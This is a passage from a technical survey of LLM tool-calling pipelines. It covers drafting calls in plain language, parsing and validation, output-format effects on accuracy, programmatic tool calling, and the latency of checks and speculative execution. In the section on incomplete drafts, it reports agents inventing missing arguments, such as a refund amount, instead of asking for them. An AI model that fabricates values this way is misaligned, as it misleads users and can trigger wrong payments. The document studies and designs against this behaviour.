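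After a rejection, the harness can return the error for a retry, as it does with native calls. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) limits the number of repairs and validates each repaired call before running it. A good error message names the field and, where possible, the acceptable values. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had agents query databases where a request for "employees" could fail because the field was named "employee_counts". If their tool found no suitable match, it returned the ten nearest names.

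Retries work well for errors of form because the validator can report the exact fault. The 1850 error never triggers a retry because no check fails. Even if a program could detect that the call was wrong, it would also need to report what was wrong with it. Ye and Yin (2026) tested this in *Feedback Makes Perfect* on a related task, translating written requirements into a logic that describes how signals such as speed may change over time.

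The models received either a specific correction or only a message that the formula was wrong and they should try again. With only the message, Qwen2.5-3B reached 17.5%, almost the same as its 17.6% with a single attempt. With specific corrections, it reached 44.0%. The much stronger Qwen3.8-Max reached 89.9% with only the message and 99.5% with corrections.

Specific feedback helps only if the parser can use it. In one of their examples, which resembles the refund error, Qwen2.5-3B read a period of 15 minutes as 15 seconds. After several corrections, it changed the period to the right 900 seconds. But its formula also left out the food pickup, delivery deadline and speed limit in the same requirement. The user kept restating them, and the model repeated the same incomplete formula until its ten rounds ran out.

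### When the draft leaves something out

Suppose the draft is "Refund the duplicate charge on order 4471", with no amount. The schema requires one, so a parser under constrained decoding must write a number to finish the call, even if it has no basis for it. Validation can have the same effect, because an error message about the missing amount encourages the model to supply one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to make up missing arguments instead of asking for them.

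*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, gives credit for asking the user, inferring the value correctly from context or explaining what is missing. It marks an agent down for inventing a value or assuming one silently. These are sensible standards for a whole agent, but a parser should be stricter about inference. If it takes the amount from the conversation, the draft no longer determines the call. It should have another permitted output instead:

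```json
{ "missing": ["amount"] }
```

The harness can return this to the drafting model, which can look up the order or ask the customer and then write a complete draft.

Permitting such an answer may not be enough. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) studied the related decision to call no tool, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each of 200 requests appeared once with a suitable tool on the list and once without. The grammar allowed ten tool names or "None". For the smallest model in English, constraining its one-line answer with the grammar raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%.

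The effect varied. In Korean, the same grammar raised that model's correct refusals by 19.5 points, mainly because it made unreadable answers readable. But constrained answers contained clearly fewer correct refusals than answers of unrestricted length in four of six combinations of model and language, and clearly more in none. Larger models may do better, but a developer who adds a "missing" option should test it on incomplete drafts.

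Training can target this behaviour too. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) generates conversations in which a user leaves out an argument, the assistant asks for it and the user supplies it.

### Comparing the call with the draft

A pipeline with a separate draft has two versions of the same request, so it can compare them before running anything. One way is to turn the call back into words. For issue_refund, a fixed template is enough: "Refund [amount] euros on order [order_id]." The wrong call becomes:

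> Refund 1850 euros on order 4471.

Next to a draft that asks for 18.50 euros, the error is obvious to a person and easy for a model to flag.

A language model can also write the sentence, which avoids the need for a template for each tool, but it may correct the call while describing it. A model that treats amounts as cents would turn 1850 back into "18.50 euros", hiding the error. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which checks translations of English into formal logic, guards against this with the instruction "Describe the formula as written; do not repair it". A template is safer for payments because it always prints the number and unit the tool will use.

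There is some evidence that translating back helps. In Ye and Yin's study, automated judgements from back-translated formulas agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases (99.5%). Models that compared the formula directly with the requirement agreed in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases. However, the back-translation method used three models and each direct comparison used one, so the extra models may explain part of the difference. Translating back also has less room to help with a refund call, because two arguments are much easier to read than a logical formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a successful round trip doesn't always mean that the original translation was right.

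The other way is to match values. Code extracts the numbers from the draft, here 18.50 and 4471, and checks that every value in the call is among them. It should compare amounts as numbers, so that 18.5 matches 18.50. The value 1850 has no match, so the harness holds the call. This check is quick and needs no model, but it wrongly blocks a call when the parser correctly converts a value, such as "yesterday" into a date. It also misses some errors. If a draft reads "Of the 37.00 euros charged on order 4471, refund 18.50", a call that refunds 37.00 passes because that number is in the draft.

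*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a checker that makes this check more flexibly. The checker uses a language model to judge whether each value can be derived from the user's request or earlier tool results, so a legitimate conversion needn't count as a mismatch. It also checks whether the tool suits the task and whether the request has more than one plausible reading.

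Any comparison of the draft and the call should look for invented values that appear only in the call. It should also look for details in the draft that are missing from the call, such as a condition to refund the customer only after the item comes back.

Neither direction catches an error that is already in the draft. If the model mistakenly drafts a refund of 81.50 euros and the parser copies the amount, the draft and the call agree. Finding the mistake requires other evidence, such as the customer's request or the order record. ProvenanceGuard has an advantage here because it compares the call with the request.

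No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a parser changes a value, so that the arguments of a call differ from those in the written draft, although several have measured something close. The rates of 0.7% to 1.8% in Wang's poker experiment are for the choice of action, and the same model wrote both the decision and the JSON. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studied agents that divide planning and acting between two roles. The roles contradicted each other about the current state of the task at a rate of 26.5% with Opus-5 in both roles and 41.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. When text replaced the screenshots, the rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, respectively. These rates measure disagreement about the situation, so they are weak evidence of how often a parser would miscopy an amount from one sentence.

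*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that generating a native call again from the same reasoning can give a different call. That is a reason to expect some mismatch between drafts and parsed calls, but it doesn't show how often parsers produce one. A developer can measure the rate by logging each draft with its call and counting the mismatches.

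## How output format affects accuracy

Experiments show that some models, mostly smaller ones, lose accuracy on tasks that take a lot of reasoning when they must answer in a set format instead of free text. It's much less clear that this also happens with tool calls. If models chose tools or arguments less well while writing JSON, that would be a strong reason to draft every call in plain language first.

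The claim that structured output lowers accuracy goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with formats such as JSON that had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Accuracy on reasoning tasks was lower with the structured formats, and it fell further as the formats became stricter. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) documented faults in some of the prompts. Two prompts listed seven answer choices but included an instruction to pick one of four, and the worked examples for a puzzle about swapped objects included one about distance runners in Ethiopia. Later studies with cleaner prompts still found a loss, but their explanations for it differ.

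### The request and the decoder

A required format can affect a model in two ways. The prompt asks for the format, so the model has to reason and format in the same output. Constrained decoding may then mask tokens while the model writes. In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues separated these effects by running each model with a free-text prompt, with a prompt that requested a format, and with the format prompt plus constrained decoding. Comparing the first two runs shows the effect of the request, and comparing the last two shows the effect of constrained decoding.

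One study tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. It used JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, giving 72 combinations of model, task and format. Format had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in 39 of these, and in 36 of the 39, asking for the format in the prompt was enough to produce the effect. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6.

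Models were less accurate when they answered in a structured format than in free text, and unreadable answers don't explain the loss. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%, yet accuracy was 55.7% with it and 57.3% without it, compared with 61.5% in free text. Answer length may explain more of the loss. In 71% of cases, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format changed the length the most. Some models apparently do less of the reasoning when they have to write it inside a structure.

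Verma reached the opposite conclusion with three models and 200 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Here the request helped two of the three models, and constrained decoding caused most of the loss in accuracy. But that conclusion depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 25.3 points to constrained decoding. The results disagree about the effect of the request, perhaps partly because the problems differed in difficulty. Qwen3-8B gained from the request on school problems, but in Lee and colleagues' test it lost 9.1 points on competition mathematics when asked for JSON.

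Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and the right answer fits the format. Masking then removes only outputs that would count as wrong anyway, and the decoder rescales the rest:

P_masked(right answer) = P(right answer) / Z

Z is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at each step of the right answer, multiplied across all the steps. It can't exceed 1, so masking can't lower the chance of the right answer. In the earlier masking example, Z was 0.50 for the token that began the amount, so the chance of starting the right amount doubled.

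The chance of starting the wrong amount also doubled. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats a malformed answer as no better than a wrong one. That makes sense for a mathematics test, but a malformed refund call pays nobody, while a valid call for 1850 pays the customer far too much. For write operations, a constraint can therefore raise accuracy and still increase the number of harmful calls.

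The proof also assumes that the reasoning is fixed. If the model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask applies from the first token and can change that reasoning. Even so, the experiments on eleven open-weight models in *Constrained Decoding* largely support Lee and colleagues. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding, and most of the difference between JSON and free text came from the prompt. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that asking for JSON affects accuracy more than constraining the decoding does, although Verma's result for Llama 3.1 8B is a good reason to test a small model before deploying it with a strict schema.

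### Hard tasks and weaker models

Lee and colleagues also tested four models that companies offer only through their own services, and three of them lost almost no accuracy when required to use a specific format. Averaged over all tasks and formats, without constrained decoding, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.2 points higher than in free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each scored 2.5 points higher. The older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower. Requiring a format therefore doesn't inevitably reduce accuracy, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to show how the newer models avoid the loss.

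Constrained decoding in XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59.4 points, while constrained decoding in JSON caused no serious loss. In XML, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much an output format reduces accuracy depends on how much capacity the model has left after solving the task. On school mathematics, where all four tested models scored at least 90% in free text, no format made a significant difference. On the hardest problems in a competition set, a detailed JSON format barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, which went from 89.3% to 88.7%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to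 34.3%.

The JSON prompt was much longer than the free-text prompt, and the extra length could itself have lowered accuracy. Fan added a control that asked for the same content (the known values, the approach, each step and its verification) in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with this prompt, so the longer instructions account for about 8 points of its loss and the format for about 28.

However, most of Haiku's loss came from a limit on response length. Fan had limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku reached 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its free-text score. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for a shortage of capacity. The format lowered its score by 28 points, although none of its responses hit the limit and raising the limit barely helped.

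Accuracy also depended on the size of the schema. Haiku scored 90.3% with a light schema that had a single field for reasoning, slightly above its free-text score in that batch, but 55.3% with the full nested schema. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that structured output doesn't reduce Haiku's accuracy, since their schemas were simple. GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% with an answer-only schema because it had nowhere to work out the answer.

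Two of Fan's results are weaker than they first appear. Fan cites Claude Opus 4.7's drop from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems as evidence that the strongest models also lose accuracy. But Opus solved 10 problems only in free text and 3 only in JSON, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.092). Fan also claims that Sonnet is unaffected, but when Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores under the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service. That may be right, but a change that harms only the most complex format still looks to developers like a loss of accuracy caused by the format.

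### Reasoning first and formatting second

If the loss comes from models reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating the two steps should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by having the open-weight models answer in free text, then using a second call to reformat the answers. Compared with direct formatting, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and significantly reduced it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points, more than the average loss.

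On the science questions, four of the six models scored 4 to 8 points higher after reformatting than they had in free text. Copying an answer into JSON can't make it more correct, so either the scoring code failed to find some answers in the free text, or the second call changed them. Correcting a wrong answer is welcome on a test, but a gain this large is worrying for uses such as a refund pipeline, where the parser should preserve the draft's answer even if it is wrong.

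Delayed formatting can also happen within one generation. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason freely until it emits a trigger token, and then the decoder enforces the JSON format. When they allowed an opening brace as a trigger, the switch sometimes came in the middle of the reasoning, and accuracy on school mathematics dropped by more than 30%. They solved this by using only the token that normally ends a model's response as the trigger. When the model finishes its answer, the decoder makes it add a structured version instead of letting it stop.

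The method adds only 5 to 20 tokens. With Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, it reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 74.7% when a second, larger model extracted the answer and 48.9% when the model reasoned inside JSON. The paper's headline gain of up to 27% over free text is little evidence of better reasoning, because the reasoning was identical in both conditions. The free-text baseline found answers using code that looked for a phrase such as "answer is:", and the constrained ending was easier to parse.

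A simpler option is to put a free-text reasoning field at the start of the schema. *Prove What You Can* (2026) does this in a system that checks logical inferences. On one dataset, the system's accuracy was within 0.1 points of a step-by-step reasoning baseline whose output had only two fields, and on the others it was 0.4 to 1.4 points higher. The two methods differ in more than format, so this is only weak evidence that the larger schema doesn't reduce accuracy. For issue_refund, a developer could add a "reason" argument before the amount. This may not be enough for weaker models, since the open-weight models in *The Format Tax* lost accuracy even though their formats put the reasoning before the answer.

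### What this means for native calls

A draft lets the model work out the request before it has to write JSON, and it gives people and programs a text they can check or edit before parsing. Reasoning before a native call can also provide the first benefit, because the model writes the call with the finished reasoning in its context.

Fan had models submit answers to hard mathematics problems through a tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote text before its native call and scored 88%, compared with 87% in free text. GPT-4o, which could choose whether to use the tool, wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 responses and scored 57%, compared with 56% in free text. But when Fan forced GPT-4o mini to call the tool, it generally wrote only the arguments, and its score fell from 60% to 10%.

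Forcing a call is therefore risky when the model has to work out the arguments. If the model can reason first, accuracy is a much weaker reason to write a separate draft. Reasoning can't serve the draft's other purpose, because editing the reasoning after the model has written the call doesn't change the call. Reasoning also doesn't always improve accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, letting the open-weight models think before a formatted answer significantly improved 43 of the 72 combinations but worsened 11, while reformatting in a second call worsened 2.

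This evidence comes mostly from mathematics, science and logic, so applying it to tool calls is an inference. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to function calling, where a schema does more than set how the output is presented. The refund of 18.50 euros takes very little reasoning, since the model only has to copy an amount and an order number. The format could more plausibly reduce accuracy when the agent has to calculate the refund from a discount, a returned item and a delivery fee.

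In Verma's experiments, constrained decoding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points in mathematics but did not lower it on tool calls. This doesn't settle whether output format affects the accuracy of tool calls, because the unconstrained calls were also in JSON. Natural Language Tools did compare plain text with native calls, but the plain text came with a checklist, and the gains for particular models changed greatly when Somma and colleagues repeated the test.

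There is little evidence about the newest models. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but it measures the variety of answers, not their accuracy. JSON made answers to open prompts such as "Pick a word" more predictable, with a much larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol than on Opus 4.8. This hardly matters when a tool call has one correct answer, such as the amount of a refund. No published study appears to measure how much accuracy OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude Fable models lose when they must follow a format. Results for recent commercial models suggest that the loss would be small on ordinary tool calls, but a developer would have to test that.

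### Programmatic tool calling

Besides drafting, the main alternative to JSON calls is programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that calls the tools. The harness gives the model a stub for each tool, a function with the tool's name and arguments. The model's program runs in a sandbox, and the stubs pass its calls to the real tools.

Suppose the shop also has a tool called get_charges, which lists the payments for an order. The model could handle the refund like this:

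```python
charges = get_charges(order_id="4471")
issue_refund(order_id="4471", amount=charges[1]["amount"])
```

The amount goes straight from the payment record to the refund, so the model can't miscopy it. Anthropic argues in *advanced tool use* that code suits loops, conditions and changes to data. Intermediate results also stay out of the model's prompt. Anthropic's guide to programmatic tool calling describes checking 20 employees' expenses with one script that makes all 20 lookups and returns only the people who are over budget. Anthropic reports that adding the method to basic search tools improved performance on two search benchmarks by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24%.

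Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared code with native JSON calls on 14 models, using 309 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Code did as well or better for 11 of them. These are some of the results:

| Model | JSON calls | Code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 |
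| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | +6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% | −1.6 |

The average is slightly lower with code because three models' scores fell sharply. These models wrote the two characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. Without those three, the average rises from 78.0% to 82.3%. Patel and colleagues conclude that how well code works depends on a model's generation. GPT-5.4 mini doesn't fit that explanation well, because it came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which both did better with code.

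The largest gains are also partly due to low starting scores. With JSON calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 10 points below GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With code, Sol scored only about a point above GPT-4o's JSON score. Either the newest models have become worse at native calls, which would be surprising, or something in the test put them at a disadvantage. The sample is also small, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points. Among the models that gained, only Sol and Terra have non-overlapping intervals for the two methods. Patel and colleagues don't claim that any single model's result is significant.

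The tests of chained calls, where one tool's result becomes the next tool's argument, have a more basic flaw because the stubs only returned the arguments they received. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7 and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference tool, ignored the output, calculated 2 × π × 7 itself and passed the result on. A model can't do this when the tool looks up data the model doesn't have, such as what a customer paid for an order. Even with this shortcut, code scored higher than JSON for only 6 of the 14 models, tied for 1 and scored lower for 7. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.5% with JSON and 73.1% with code, although the paper states that all five Anthropic models matched or beat their JSON scores in these additional tests.

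Code has a clearer advantage when an agent must make many independent calls. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tests of up to 70 at a time but failed every test with 100. With code, it completed the 100-call tests too. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in either format, so not all models have this limit.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) gives better evidence on chained calls because the scripts had to use results returned by simulated tools. Rai fixed the main comparisons in advance and tested three open-weight models on 119 tasks, such as adding up invoices or acting on a record only if it met a condition. Rai also ran the code version with and without a description of what each tool returns.

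| Model | JSON calls | Code, results described | Code, results not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the descriptions, code clearly beat JSON calls for Qwen and Nemotron, but the gain for Gemma was too small to be conclusive. Code also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens across the three models. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did far worse with code than with JSON calls. A model that makes one call at a time sees each result before it writes the next call, but a script processes results the model hasn't seen. If get_charges returned amounts in cents, the refund script above would pay 1,850 euros and the model would have no chance to notice.

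Rai's tasks came from only 21 templates, and Rai wrote the descriptions by hand after trying them on similar tasks. The models also ran without thinking, so the study doesn't show whether code would still outperform native calls made after reasoning. In a different setting, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, limited software-writing agents to code execution, which changed the success rate by less than 3 points, according to Patel and colleagues. Code is a serious alternative to JSON for long chains and large batches, but these results give little reason to use it for a single refund.

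### Inspecting a script with many calls

Programmatic tool calling also changes what a checker can inspect. As *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes it, one generated program contains the whole plan, including the tool calls, the order in which they run and the final result. Suppose the shop discovers that a fault has charged 20 customers twice, and the agent writes:

```python
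for charge in find_duplicate_charges():
    issue_refund(order_id=charge["order_id"], amount=charge["amount"])
```

Someone who reads this script before it runs can see that it will refund every duplicate charge, but not the number of refunds, their recipients or their amounts, because those values don't exist until the first tool returns. Scanning the code for tool names can't reveal them either. If the harness lets the script run to the end after one approval, nobody inspects the individual refunds.

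The harness can instead pause the script at each tool call. Anthropic's version does this for tools that the developer runs. The developer's program receives an ordinary structured call with the tool's name, its arguments and a field identifying the script that made the call. The developer can then check this call like any native call, and the script continues once it has the result.

Checking each call separately can miss the calls' combined effect. A limit of 50 euros per refund would allow 20 refunds of 18.50 euros, a total of 370 euros. And if the checker denies the fifth refund, the first four have already gone through. For scripts that write data, a developer needs to check each call, limit the number of calls or their total, and decide what happens to completed calls when a later one fails.

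## The time cost of drafting and checking

Immediacy is the delay between the model's decision to call a tool and the tool's effect. With native calling, this is little more than the tool's running time, because the harness can run the call as soon as the model has written it. A pipeline that drafts and checks calls adds the time needed to parse and inspect them. Immediacy excludes the time before the model decides, which is much of the total time a task takes. For example, an agent can reason about a customer's complaint for a minute and still send the refund one second after deciding on it.

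### Adding up the delays

An agent usually needs one tool's result before it can choose the next call, so the delays add up over a task. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, approximate the total as:

T_loop = Σ_i [ T_llm(i) + max over a in B_i of T_tool(a) ]

T_llm(i) is the model's time in turn i, B_i is the set of calls it makes in that turn, and T_tool(a) is the running time of call a. Only the slowest call in a turn counts because calls in the same turn can run at the same time. In practice, this overlap saves little. In the long software tasks that Yu and colleagues examined, an average run made 266 calls in 242 turns and spent 9,315 seconds running tools, and running calls in parallel saved 54 seconds.

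With a parser and a check, each call goes through two more stages before its tool starts:

T_split = Σ_i [ T_llm(i) + max over a in B_i of ( T_parse(a) + T_check(a) + T_tool(a) ) ]

Suppose a support agent makes ten calls, one per turn, and two of them are writes. The model takes 3 seconds per turn, and each tool call takes 1 second to run. Parsing a draft takes 0.4 seconds, checking a call against a written rule takes 0.01, and having a second model check it takes 1.5. These numbers are illustrative.

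| Pipeline | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Native calls, no checks | 10 × (3 + 1) | 40.0 s |
| Parser and rule check on every call | 40 + 10 × (0.4 + 0.01) | 44.1 s |
| The same, with a model check on the two writes | 44.1 + 2 × 1.5 | 47.1 s |
| The same, with a model check on all ten calls | 44.1 + 10 × 1.5 | 59.1 s |

The rule check takes a tenth of a second over the whole task, so there is no reason to limit its use. The model check is worth limiting because using it on the eight reads adds 12 seconds. A refund takes effect 2.91 seconds after the model finishes the draft, compared with 1 second after a native call.

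The example assumes that nothing fails. If a native call fails and the model has to try again, the extra turn takes about 4 seconds, as long as parsing all ten drafts. A parser that prevents one failure per task would therefore save about as much time as it adds.

Real delays also vary much more. *TraceLab* (2026) covers 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's Codex and compares each call's full duration with the tool's reported running time. The difference includes time spent on approvals, starting a command line and returning the output. Its median was 0.13 seconds, but its mean was 1.11 seconds because it reached 10 seconds or more in about one call in a hundred. The researchers suspect that approvals, whether by a person or an automatic reviewer, cause these long waits.

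### FREYR: a staged pipeline that was faster

Splitting a call can also save time by shortening the prompts and reducing retries. Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2025), in *FREYR*, built a pipeline with four modules, each a language model with its own prompt:

- The intent module reads the user's request with short descriptions of the tools and lists the tools to use.
- The parameter module receives the full description of one chosen tool and writes its arguments.
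- The summary module tells the user what changed.
- The chat module answers when the request needs no tool.

The intent module writes a comma-separated list, the parameter module writes a bulleted list, and ordinary code turns both into calls. The two lists together serve as the draft, although they are more regular than a sentence. If a call fails, the parameter module gets the error message and tries again, up to three times.

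The test used LLMaker, a program in which a designer edits the levels of a dungeon game by typing requests. It has 16 functions for adding, changing and removing things such as rooms, monsters and traps. The five test cases increased in difficulty, and the hardest, T5, had 13 requests, including "Change one of the angels to a capybara monster". Each request started from a prepared level, so a mistake on one couldn't affect the next. A request succeeded only if the change was valid and matched what was asked.

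Gallotta and colleagues compared FREYR with native calling through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Each cell below gives the share of successful steps and the time per step, with FREYR's result first.

| Test case | Command-R 35B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 83% / 47%, 8.5 s / 52.0 s | 86% / 41%, 3.2 s / 4.7 s | 71% / 37%, 2.5 s / 7.0 s |
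| T2 | 98% / 27%, 6.0 s / 52.9 s | 71% / 38%, 3.9 s / 4.4 s | 89% / 21%, 1.6 s / 5.1 s |
| T3 | 90% / 36%, 8.2 s / 50.3 s | 60% / 28%, 4.3 s / 4.5 s | 86% / 23%, 1.7 s / 5.3 s |
| T4 | 68% / 25%, 8.4 s / 44.0 s | 54% / 17%, 3.5 s / 5.0 s | 52% / 25%, 1.9 s / 3.9 s |
| T5 | 51% / 28%, 10.9 s / 95.0 s | 12% / 29%, 8.1 s / 9.0 s | 28% / 44%, 4.9 s / 7.8 s |

FREYR took less time on average than native calling in all 15 comparisons, although for Llama the difference was statistically significant only on T1 and T4. Shorter prompts explain part of this. Native calling puts the schemas of all 16 functions in the prompt, which takes about 3,900 tokens, whereas FREYR's parameter module receives only the relevant tool's schema. On T1, Qwen's input was 2,041 tokens per step with FREYR and 9,868 with native calling, including retries. Retries also add time, and most of the native failures came from models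 repeating wrong arguments until their retries ran out.

On T5, FREYR was less accurate for two of the three models. Llama listed too many intents, which ended the step early, and Qwen failed to correct badly formed calls. The paper says in one sentence that only Llama did worse, but another sentence and the results table show that Qwen did too. A lower average time is of little use when only 12% of the steps succeed.

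The speed comparison also favours FREYR because its summary and chat modules used a version of Qwen with only 0.5 billion parameters, while native calling used the full model for everything, including the reply to the user. Some of the time saved therefore comes from using a smaller model to write the reply, which any agent could do whether or not it splits its calls.

The baseline was also weak. In an earlier test of LLMaker, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed every test case with native calling, taking roughly 5 to 10 seconds per request. FREYR's models were mostly faster than that but far less accurate. The result is good evidence that a staged pipeline can help small models on a desktop computer, but we can infer little from it about large commercial ones.

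Servers also process long prompts faster when they can reuse stored work from text they have already processed. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.3 seconds to process a 15,000-token prompt with Qwen3-32B, and about 0.05 seconds with reuse. An agent that sends the same schemas every turn would then save much less time by leaving them out.

### Starting a tool before the model has decided

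Speculative execution starts the tool early instead of delaying it with a check. The harness guesses the next call and runs it while the model is still reasoning. If the model then makes the same call, the result is already available or on its way. If not, the harness discards the result and runs the call the model made. Researchers often call the guess a draft, but it is usually already a structured call rather than plain language for a parser to convert.

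Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, sent each prompt to a large model and a much smaller one at the same time and ran whatever call the small model proposed. They give the time for N turns as:

T_spec = α × N × max(G, g + T) + (1 − α) × N × (G + T)

G is the large model's time per turn, g is the small model's, T is the tool's, and α is the share of correct guesses. After a correct guess, the agent waits for either the large model or the small model followed by the tool, whichever takes longer, so the wait is max(G, g + T). The speedup is always less than double because the agent can overlap the two waits but must still sit through the longer one.

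In the illustrative task, a small model that took 0.5 seconds and guessed 80% of the calls correctly would cut the native time from 40 seconds to 32. Nichols and colleagues saved 6% to 21% of the time in experiments with simulated tools that took 0.5 to 3 seconds on average. The savings were largest when the tools took about as long as the model. The researchers limited the method to tools that use few resources and neither need nor change stored state.

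SPORK drafts tool calls with the main model instead of a second one. Once the model has produced its first token, the harness also sends it a copy of the prompt that ends at the beginning of a tool call, so the model has to complete the call immediately. If the model assigns a high enough probability to every token of the tool's name, the harness starts the tool while the original reasoning continues. The harness uses the result only if the final call has exactly the same name and arguments.

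Right after the first token, these guesses named the right tool in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases across five benchmarks. This fits the finding of Esakkiraja and colleagues that a model's internal activations can reveal its choice before it reasons. The arguments take much longer to settle. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, only 7.6% of the earliest guesses had exactly the right arguments, compared with 97.5% at the end of the reasoning. The choice to issue a refund may therefore be settled well before the amount.

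With real web searches on GAIA, SPORK cut the median time per question by 10%, from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds, and the 95th-percentile time by 18%, from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. But with reasoning turned off, SPORK slowed the agent on another benchmark, because the model finished its call before the guess could help.

TomasuLLM predicts several calls ahead. One small model proposes the next call and another predicts its result, so the harness can propose the following call without waiting. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the workspace. Before passing the result to the main agent, the harness confirms that the agent has issued the same call, that the files the tool read haven't changed, that the recorded result is intact, and that the call's changes still apply. Yu and colleagues measured average speed-ups of 1.27 to 1.35 times on three software benchmarks. On one of them, SWE-bench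 Verified, the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks with or without early execution.

Streaming execution also starts tools early, but without guessing. In *GhostShell*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a robot carry out each call as soon as the model finished writing it, without waiting for the rest of the response. The robot could stand up before the model had finished describing the dance that followed. The harness can still inspect each call, because the call is complete, but it can't inspect the whole response before acting. It might pay the first of 20 refunds before the model has written the other 19 calls. Gong and colleagues excluded reasoning models because a long wait before the first action doesn't suit a robot. Their experiments measured whether the robot behaved correctly, not how much time streaming saved.

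### Why the possible gains differ so much

Hiding tools can save only the time that tools take. If they account for a fraction f of the total, hiding all of it makes the agent 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. Mitra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, found a much smaller fraction than the earlier studies:

| Workload | Measured by | Tools' share of time | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
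| τ²-bench (customer service) | Mitra and colleagues | 4.1% | 1.04× |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Bai and colleagues | 16% | 1.19× |
| GAIA (research questions) | Bai and colleagues | 19% | 1.23× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Yu and colleagues | 35% | 1.54× |
| BrowseComp (web browsing) | Bai and colleagues | 37% | 1.58× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Yu and colleagues | 40% | 1.67× |

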